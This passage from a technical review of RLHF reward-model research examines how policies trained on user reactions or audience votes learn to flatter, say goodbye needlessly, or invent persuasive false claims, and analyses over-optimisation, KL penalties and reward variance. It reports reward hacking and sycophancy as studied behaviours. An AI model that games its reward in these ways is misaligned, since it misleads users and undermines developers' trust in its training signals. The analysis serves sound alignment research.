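Han and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on single responses can learn to rank pairs. On a public preference dataset, it was only about 3% less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model. But they trained it on one response picked at random from each pair, so every prompt had an even chance of a positive label. The classifier therefore couldn't rely on learning which prompts attract approval, as it could with Reddit votes or hearts.

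They then trained three policies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted love reactions. Each policy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in love reactions from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
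| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The reward model predicted hearts correctly throughout. When the policy's predicted score rose, users gave more hearts, although the 28% increase was only from about 1 to 1.3 per thousand messages. This differs from over-optimisation of a faulty prediction because hearts kept increasing while other qualities declined.

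The policies became more cheerful and began to say goodbye too often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so the policies learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation. In one example, the policy with a weight of 0.1 said goodbye to a user who had just greeted it. The policy with a weight of 0.3 kept saying goodbye when a user typed gibberish.

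Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. But at 0.1 the rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled, and the policy asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their claim in the introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained is also generous. The helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. If the fall were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply 56% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. This estimate relies on the helpfulness reward model's scores because the paper reports no human ratings of the final policies.

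The usual check for length bias would not have revealed a problem, because the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with length and the policies' replies changed in length by at most 2%. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which is consistent with the fall in truthfulness after training on Reddit votes.

### Training directly on an audience's choices

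Flaws in the reward model could still explain the farewells. El and Zou (2025) removed that possibility in *Moloch's Bargain* by training policies directly on an audience's choices, without a reward model.

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with 1,024 training items for each task. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a different personality and background, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers preferred.

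In the test, the trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
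| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 points | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 points | 7.78% | 6.64% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. But the increase in sales was small, at about five more messages in 1,024 for Qwen and one for Llama. The clearest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, at about 24 more messages, while Llama's posts became more accurate. The abstract sounds more alarming because it reports relative increases. For sales and elections, it also pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another.

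El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by details such as age, income and education. Training again made the messages more popular. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns both rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on who judges the messages and which harm one measures.

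Simulated readers may be easier to fool than people, but they weren't entirely unrepresentative. In 925 comparisons, people said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time. (This Llama had also learned to predict the simulated readers' comments.)

The readers saw only the competing messages, without the product description, biography or article. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. Readers couldn't notice this, just as the reward models in the reading-comprehension experiment couldn't check an argument against its passage. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalize some invented claims. A customer who received the wrong case would certainly object, but a thumbs-up given at the time of reading can't reflect that objection.

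### What user feedback catches

Developers still have good reasons to want user feedback. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what users need. Millions of users bring their own problems in their own languages. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Meta's experience with chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger supports this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased user engagement in week-long live tests. Real conversations also exposed failures that the preference data hadn't prevented. The model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, favoured the English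 replies. The developers collected failures from live conversations, along with extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

In the Hindi case, user data helped the developers find a fault, and people then decided what a good reply would be. Rewarding a policy for user reactions leaves that decision to the reactions. Nie and colleagues tried reward models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

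- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others, such as generating images. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use.
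- The model relies too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

The last two resemble how readily a subreddit's users upvote, and would largely cancel out in a comparison of replies to the same prompt. The first two are more dangerous because the policy controls whether it asks a question or flatters someone.

### How much weight user feedback can bear

The simplest precaution is to give predicted love reactions a small weight. Han and colleagues tried several weights and preferred 0.1 to 0.3, but that range isn't a safe setting for other systems, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of each reward and on what the other rewards penalise. They also suggest, but haven't tested, counting predicted love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell in reply to a greeting would then earn nothing, while one at the end of a conversation still could.

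Nie and colleagues keep annotators' preferences as the main reward and use predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies when selecting examples for fine-tuning. They also limit how far training may go. A reward model trained on user traffic scored their twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. Since then, the developers have treated such disagreement between reward models as a warning and aimed to keep win rates below 65%, a threshold based on experience with a handful of versions of one product.

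OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction is harder than it sounds. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues studied a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict many user behaviours, such as agreeing, reporting an insight or returning days later. They then simulated conversations in which the chatbot chose the best of four replies according to different combinations of these predictions.

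Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would return raised the simulated return rate by only 0.78 percentage points, because one reply hardly affects whether someone comes back days later. Choosing by predicted agreement alone raised it by 1.47 points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from a combination of 26 signals. But users who got the agreeable replies wrote 2.4 fewer words per message. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The 26-signal combination increased positive emotion and left signs of distress almost unchanged.

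A developer who looked only at return rates would have seen little reason to prefer the combination. The difference appeared because the simulation also measured disclosure and distress. Similarly, a sycophancy evaluation might have given OpenAI's testers stronger evidence than their impressions.

The combination was still unsafe to optimise without restriction. When Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on it with online reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often. For the live product, they instead trained a policy on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies from the existing model. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users per group, the share who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users more often expressed insight and positive emotion. The researchers chose the weights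 by hand and read simulated conversations before deployment. They didn't measure whether users' symptoms improved, so even this more careful reward depends on the assumption that users who return and sound better have improved.

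## How optimisation magnifies reward errors

A reward model's mistakes do more damage the further a policy is trained against it. Early in training, most responses with high scores are also good, but later the policy finds more responses that score well by mistake. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

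To find when the true reward starts to fall, experimenters need to measure it throughout training, and collecting that many human judgements would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges.

### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with six billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the six-billion-parameter model.

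On average, the judge's scores rose and then fell while the proxies' scores kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the judge scored at 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the judge scored at −0.34. The judge makes mistakes too. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes, which the judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

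For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

true reward = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They calculated that divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient a determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how fast errors eat into the gain, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, best-of-10 raises the true reward by 0.83, best-of-147 by 1.00 and best-of-60,000 by only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

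The curve for PPO falls more gradually:

true reward = d(a − b·log d).

This formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward.

PPO moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. In its tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO stayed well below it.

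### Better proxies did better

Gao and colleagues' results support the usual view that a reward model which predicts judgements better also trains a better policy. In the PPO runs, a was about the same for every size of proxy, but b was smaller for larger ones. The peak of the PPO curve is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so small changes in b matter a great deal. If a is 1, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 55 and raises the true reward there from 1.4 to 2.5. (These values are also invented.)

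More data helped too, once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, it predicted little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684 and did not improve the true reward. Using 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better result. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss.

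The policy's size had little effect on how far it could be optimised before its true reward began to fall. A policy with six billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

All these proxies learned from the judge's labels without added noise, and none received extra inputs such as a forum's name. They differed mainly in how closely they approximated the judge. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy helps when reward models differ in this way, but it doesn't test what happens when one gains accuracy from a shortcut. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out the mistakes people make when they judge responses.

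### Ninety pairs of judge and proxy

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 105,000 preference pairs, after flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then used each reward model in turn as the judge and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations of judge and proxy.

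They measured each policy's outcome as a share of the gain that was available:

(gain from training on the proxy) / (gain from training on the judge),

with the judge scoring both gains. They used best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt, and PPO without a KL penalty.

The Spearman correlation between pairwise accuracy and this outcome was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.) Accuracy was clearly informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could train very different policies, and the most accurate proxy often failed to train the best policy. Wen and colleagues ranked the policies and averaged the reciprocal of the rank achieved by the most accurate proxy's policy. This average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO.

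These figures are less precise than they look because the 90 combinations share only ten reward models. A second set of PPO results for the same reward models, also without a KL penalty, has a correlation of 0.484 instead of 0.610.

Random label flips also favour accuracy as a predictor, because they add noise to the training data but give the reward model no new shortcut to learn. Wen and colleagues used best-of-n to test two other ways of producing different reward models. They trained Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on the same data, and separately varied how much of the data each reward model received. Accuracy predicted the outcome significantly less well when the amount of data varied.

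### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on responses from the policy it will train didn't reliably help. Compared with testing on responses from various models in a public benchmark, this lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.753 to 0.644 and raised it for PPO from 0.610 to 0.648.

The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n on pairs that compared a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO on pairs that compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method moves the policy. PPO optimises more aggressively, so it more often produces responses at the top of the range, and mistakes there do more harm.

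The choice of prompts also affected the correlation, which weakened for PPO when the test prompts were reworded versions of those used to evaluate the policy. With best-of-n, accuracy on one type of prompt predicted results on the same type fairly well, both for programming (0.717) and for mathematics (0.610). With PPO, accuracy on mathematics barely predicted results on mathematics (0.145).

Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons. With the number of comparisons held constant, the extra responses still helped for best-of-n but did not help significantly for PPO.

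### When errors are independent noise

The simplest model of an imperfect reward is

proxy reward = true reward + noise,

where both parts follow normal distributions and the noise has nothing to do with the true reward. Choosing the response with the highest proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, an effect known as regressional Goodhart.

Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across responses to one prompt. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how accuracy relates to over-optimisation in this model. A standard result for normal distributions gives the accuracy exactly:

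pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Gao and colleagues prove the other half of the relation. If a response's proxy reward is c points above average, its true reward is on average ρ²·c points above average, so ρ² is the share of the proxy gain that carries over to the true reward. The table applies both results to best-of-100, with gains in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Share of gain that is real | Proxy gain | True gain |
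|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 4.27 | 1.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 3.10 | 2.03 |

The gain measured by the reward model's own scores is largest for the least accurate model, because noise spreads its scores more widely. But the true gain rises with both accuracy and n. At an accuracy of 0.70, going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,000 increases it from 1.47 to 1.91.

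In this model, a more accurate reward model always trains a better policy, and further optimisation never does harm. This model can't produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues observed, or a result like the Reddit experiment's, in which the more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. Wen and colleagues' results only partly fit it. With one of their reward models as the judge, the true reward hardly fell as n grew. With another, trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some of the errors must therefore be of a different kind from those in this model.

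### Rare errors at the top

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised so persistently that training collapsed.

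If such responses are rare at the start, accuracy will hardly register the error. Suppose a policy gives a good response 49% of the time, an ordinary one 49% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), but the two reward models below are invented:

- Model A scores good responses at 0.6, ordinary ones at 0.4 and broken ones at 0.9.
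- Model B scores broken responses at 0.1. On three quarters of prompts it scores good responses at 0.6 and ordinary ones at 0.4, and on the other quarter it swaps those two scores.

Pairwise accuracy here is measured on pairs of different kinds of response, drawn from the starting policy. The last three columns give the average true reward of the optimal policy for different values of β, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Before training, the average true reward is 0.743.

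| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.763 | 0.670 | 0.429 |
| B | 77% | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.822 |

The two reward models are equally useful under mild optimisation. With stronger optimisation, the more accurate one trains a policy worse than the starting policy, because broken responses rise from 2% of the policy's output to 42% and then 94%. Model B makes many more mistakes, but none can do much harm.

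Making the broken response rarer improves A's accuracy but does little to protect the policy. If it appeared once in a million responses, A would order almost every pair correctly. Yet the broken response would still become as common as the good one once β fell to about 0.023, compared with about 0.094 at the original rate of 2%. Making the broken response 20,000 times rarer therefore lets the developer lower β only about four times further before the two responses are equally common.

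Fluri, Lang and colleagues sum up the problem in the subtitle of a 2024 paper: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how much worse the policy that training produces performs than the best one it could have produced.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the optimal policy, an error's influence grows exponentially with the score at which it occurs. The proof assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy has the same spread of scores but gives some of them to the wrong responses.

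Their formula can be used to compare two extreme reward models. One ranks everything correctly except the best tenth of responses, which it puts in reverse order, giving it a pairwise accuracy of 99%. The other ranks the best tenth correctly but puts the remaining nine tenths in reverse order, giving it an accuracy of only 19%. At a β of 0.1, the more accurate model trains the better policy, with an average true reward of 0.89 compared with 0.64. At a β of 0.01, the less accurate model trains the better policy, with an average of 0.99 compared with 0.91.

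But 0.91 is still a good result, because even the worst response in the best tenth is good. Serious harm requires a bad response with a very high score. Zhang and colleagues assume that a response's score depends only on its true reward, so their proof excludes cases where good and bad responses get the same score. A preference for long answers breaks this assumption, because it gives different scores to equally good answers.

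Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory. They scored responses with written lists of criteria, and had GPT-4.1 improve the lists by comparing pairs of answers. Comparing one pair of good answers raised the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model from 31.3% to 33.5%. Comparing one pair of very good answers raised it to 36.8%, and comparing four varied pairs of very good answers raised it to 39.7%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so it was partly applying its own criteria. Very good answers are hard to collect because the starting policy rarely writes them, and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from stronger models.

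### When scores for bad responses are less reliable

Noise in the reward model can do harm even if it is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. Given one good and one bad response, the model scores the good one higher 83% of the time. Among responses that score above 1.5, 60% are good. Above 2, only 25% are good, and above 4 almost none are, because a good response would need an error of six standard deviations to score that high. Best-of-n with a large n will therefore nearly always choose a bad response.

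Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random as n grows, whenever normally distributed errors vary most for responses of below-average quality. In one of their simulations, the true reward fell as n increased even though the reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. This happens because best-of-n uses so little of the score range. With n = 64, nearly half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores.

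They also looked for such failures in 65 combinations of tasks and real reward models, with 32 responses per prompt. Failures were rare, and all of them occurred in programming tasks. This is reassuring for small values of n, but 32 responses can't reveal an error that only shows up among thousands of responses.

In another experiment, Gui and colleagues had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, correctness showed no clear decline as n grew. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell six percentage points by n = 256. This decline nearly disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual format, so the unfamiliar format seems to have contributed more to it than the missing information did. Blank metadata fields could have had a similar effect in the Reddit experiment, if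 Scott and Roberts used them.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution has a heavy tail if enormous errors are rare but still much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has such a tail.

Suppose the probability that a response scores above t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such a response once in every 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least about 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the policy instead gives a response that scores above a million once in every million times, its average reward rises by about as much, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. In both cases, the true reward barely changes, because nearly all the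 responses are the same as before and the rare ones score highly through error.

An exponential tail doesn't allow this. If the probability of scoring above t is e^(−t), a policy that scores above 1,000 once in 1,000 times has a KL divergence of about 1, and choosing a higher score doesn't reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β can raise the true reward to any level if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

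They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. Both models are small and several years old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

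Kwa and colleagues therefore doubt that heavy tails explain the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They think the errors more likely depend on the true reward, as would happen if bad responses were scored less reliably. Heavy tails can't explain the Reddit result, because the reward there was a probability and couldn't exceed 1.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how much any error can change the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the optimal policy for the proxy is the optimal policy for the true reward with each response's probability multiplied by e^(error/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.3, the response's relative probability rises by a factor of about 20 at a β of 0.1 and about 400 at a β of 0.05.

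They conclude that the loss from using a proxy grows with the size of the error and as β falls, which is true of the worst case but not of every case. If the proxy and the true reward agree on the best response, the loss disappears as β approaches zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors even help a policy learn. Its measures account for whether an error is harmful, and they typically predict the trained policy's performance better than standard measures do.

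Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for bounded rewards and a fixed β, the loss is at most a constant times the typical size of the error on the starting policy's responses. A small enough error is therefore safe at any given β. But the broken-response example shows that the constant must grow as β falls, so a reward model that is accurate enough for mild optimisation may not be for strong optimisation.

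Under the Reddit experiment's mild KL penalty, even the optimal policy would produce any given kind of response at most about seven times as often as before training. If PPO came close to that policy, Falcon-1B's decline is unlikely to have come from over-optimising a very rare error. It more plausibly came from errors in how the reward model scored common responses.

A KL penalty has drawbacks too. If the reward model's errors are independent noise, the policy would keep improving without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and proposes steering training towards responses that the reward model still scores accurately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty leaves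 the errors in place, and some recent large-scale training does without it.

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier. Runs with different penalties had the same true reward at the same distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a moderate penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation between reward model accuracy and the PPO outcome from 0.484 to 0.669, but it also made the most accurate reward model less likely to train the best policy.

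Early stopping works against rare errors and against noisier scores for bad responses, provided the developer knows when to stop. The proxy reward doesn't show when, because it keeps rising past that point. Gao and colleagues could find the peak from the judge's scores, but a developer needs new human judgements at several points in training. A heavy-tailed error is harder to notice from the KL divergence, which may remain tiny. The sign of such an error is that the proxy reward rises sharply while people see no improvement.

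For best-of-n, early stopping means limiting n. Gui and colleagues use half of a set of responses of known quality to check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average. If so, they choose a limit for n and test it on the other half. This check was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. Accuracy therefore appears to be a useful warning even when the failures are among the highest-scoring responses.

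### Ensembles and new judgements

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models and works best against independent noise. Under the normal model above, averaging four reward models that are each 70% accurate gives an accuracy of 81% and raises the share of the gain that is real from 35% to 68%. More generally, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward approaches the best achievable value as the ensemble grows, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models.

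Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume in their proof that the reward models' errors average out to zero, and they leave systematic errors to future work. Models trained on the same preferences may all favour long answers, for example, and averaging would preserve that bias.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps against a rare error only if they don't all share it. In the example with broken responses, suppose one reward model in five scores them 0.9 and the others score them 0.1. The average is 0.26, which is below the score of an ordinary response, so the policy no longer gains by producing them. If all five models make the same mistake, the average is no better than a single model's score. Averaging also makes scores for bad responses less noisy, but if they remain noisier than scores for good ones, the decline still happens at a larger n. Averaging does little against heavy-tailed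 errors, because an error of 1,000 in one model of five still adds 200 to the average. Taking the median would avoid this unless at least three of the five models made similar errors.

A developer can correct the reward model's errors by pausing training, having people compare the policy's latest responses and training a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the true reward, if a and b stay the same each round. With a = 1, b = 1/2 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain in true reward from 1.4 to 3.2. They didn't test this prediction, and new comparisons didn't fix the policy in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments.

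## Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A policy learns so slowly from some accurate reward models that a less accurate one produces a better policy by the time training stops. This is almost the opposite of over-optimisation, in which training too far on a flawed reward harms the policy.

### A paradox in question answering

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not from the most accurate ones available. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using several passages of source text. The policies were three sizes of T5, a family of language models from 2020 that are tiny by current standards.

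The researchers built reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness from Longformer, a network designed for long texts. They varied the models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. They then trained the policies with PPO and evaluated the results with three separate reward models.

| Quality | Reward models' training steps | Their accuracy | Accuracy of the final judge |
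|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.696 |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.709 |

Even the best of these reward models got 23% to 31% of cases wrong, so they were "highly accurate" only relative to the others. The final judges were hardly better, and no people checked the answers. If the relevance judge is right 69.6% of the time on relevant and irrelevant sentences alike, a ten-point rise in the true percentage of relevant sentences raises the percentage it accepts by only about four points. A policy could gain as much without improving if its style happened to make the judge accept slightly more irrelevant sentences.

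This weakness doesn't obviously favour the moderate reward models, though. If the judges made the same mistakes as the most accurate reward models, they would tend to give higher scores to the policies trained on those models, but the opposite happened.

Chance is a more serious problem. The published settings list a single random seed, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. They compared many reward models and picked the best result for each task. If there were ten reward models per task and accuracy made no difference, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. Over three tasks and three policy sizes, it would come first in none of the nine combinations about 39% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link between accuracy and policy quality in this range, but only weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better.

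The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. Training ended once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed 20, so a reward model that moved the policy quickly may have trained it for fewer steps. The paper doesn't report which runs ended this way.

Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had overfitted its training data should have done worse. They may mean that the policy overfitted the reward model, which is over-optimisation, but the limit on KL divergence was meant to prevent that. Razin and colleagues cite this result as a reason to look beyond accuracy, and offer a different explanation.

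### Reward variance

Policy-gradient training depends on the distances between a reward model's scores, which accuracy ignores. Razin and colleagues measure these distances by the reward variance, which for prompt x and policy π is

Var = average over y from π of (r(x, y) − V)²,

where V is the policy's average score on the prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. A response that the policy almost never gives therefore contributes little, however extreme its score.

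To see how this affects training, take a policy that can give only three replies to a prompt. Each reply has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for a reply's logit is

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

that is, the reply's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The table calls this the push. The two reward models, Wide and Narrow, are invented.

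| Reply | Probability | Score from Wide | Push from Wide | Score from Narrow | Push from Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 49.5% | 1.0 | +0.475 | 1.0 | +0.034 |
| Second | 49.5% | −0.9 | −0.465 | 0.9 | −0.015 |
| Worst | 1% | −1.0 | −0.010 | −1.0 | −0.019 |

Both reward models order all three pairs correctly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But Wide pushes the best reply up about 14 times as hard, because Narrow spends most of its range on a reply that the policy rarely gives. The reward variance is 0.90 with Wide and 0.04 with Narrow. (For a policy like this one, the length of the gradient can never exceed the square root of the variance, since the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself.)

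Without a KL penalty, training with either reward model would eventually lead the policy to give only the best reply. With a β of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the best reply nearly always under Wide but only 73% of the time under Narrow. Best-of-n would choose the same reply under either. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because the response it ranks highest also has the highest true reward.

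Slow learning isn't always harmful. If the second reply really is almost as good as the best one, Narrow describes the true reward better than Wide does, and a policy that still splits its probability between the two replies loses very little true reward. Low variance does harm when the reward model gives similar scores to responses that differ a lot in quality. A reward that is a probability can do this when it saturates near 0 or 1, as may have happened in the Reddit experiment.

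### What the theorem says

The main theorem gives a minimum time for a policy to improve. Choose any prompt and any measure of quality, including the true reward. The time the policy needs to raise its average on that measure by a set amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

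Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training begins. Without this result, a small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to prove that training is slow.

The theorem holds for any language model that produces its next-token probabilities in the usual way, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length and with the square of a number that measures how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its parameters. For responses of up to 512 tokens, the length alone makes the constant about 260,000 times smaller. The theorem therefore shows how the minimum time grows as variance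 falls, but it can't be used to predict how many steps a run will need, and it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast.

A second theorem compares two reward models for a simplified policy that has a separate logit for every response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it fairly quickly. The inaccurate one gives its top score to a single good response and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, it orders at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. Training with it still improves the true reward, as long as the KL penalty is small, because the policy only has to learn to give that one response.

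The full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies, so at almost any level of accuracy some reward models teach quickly and others slowly. It therefore doesn't imply that accuracy makes a reward model teach slowly.

### Six reward models and a Pythia policy

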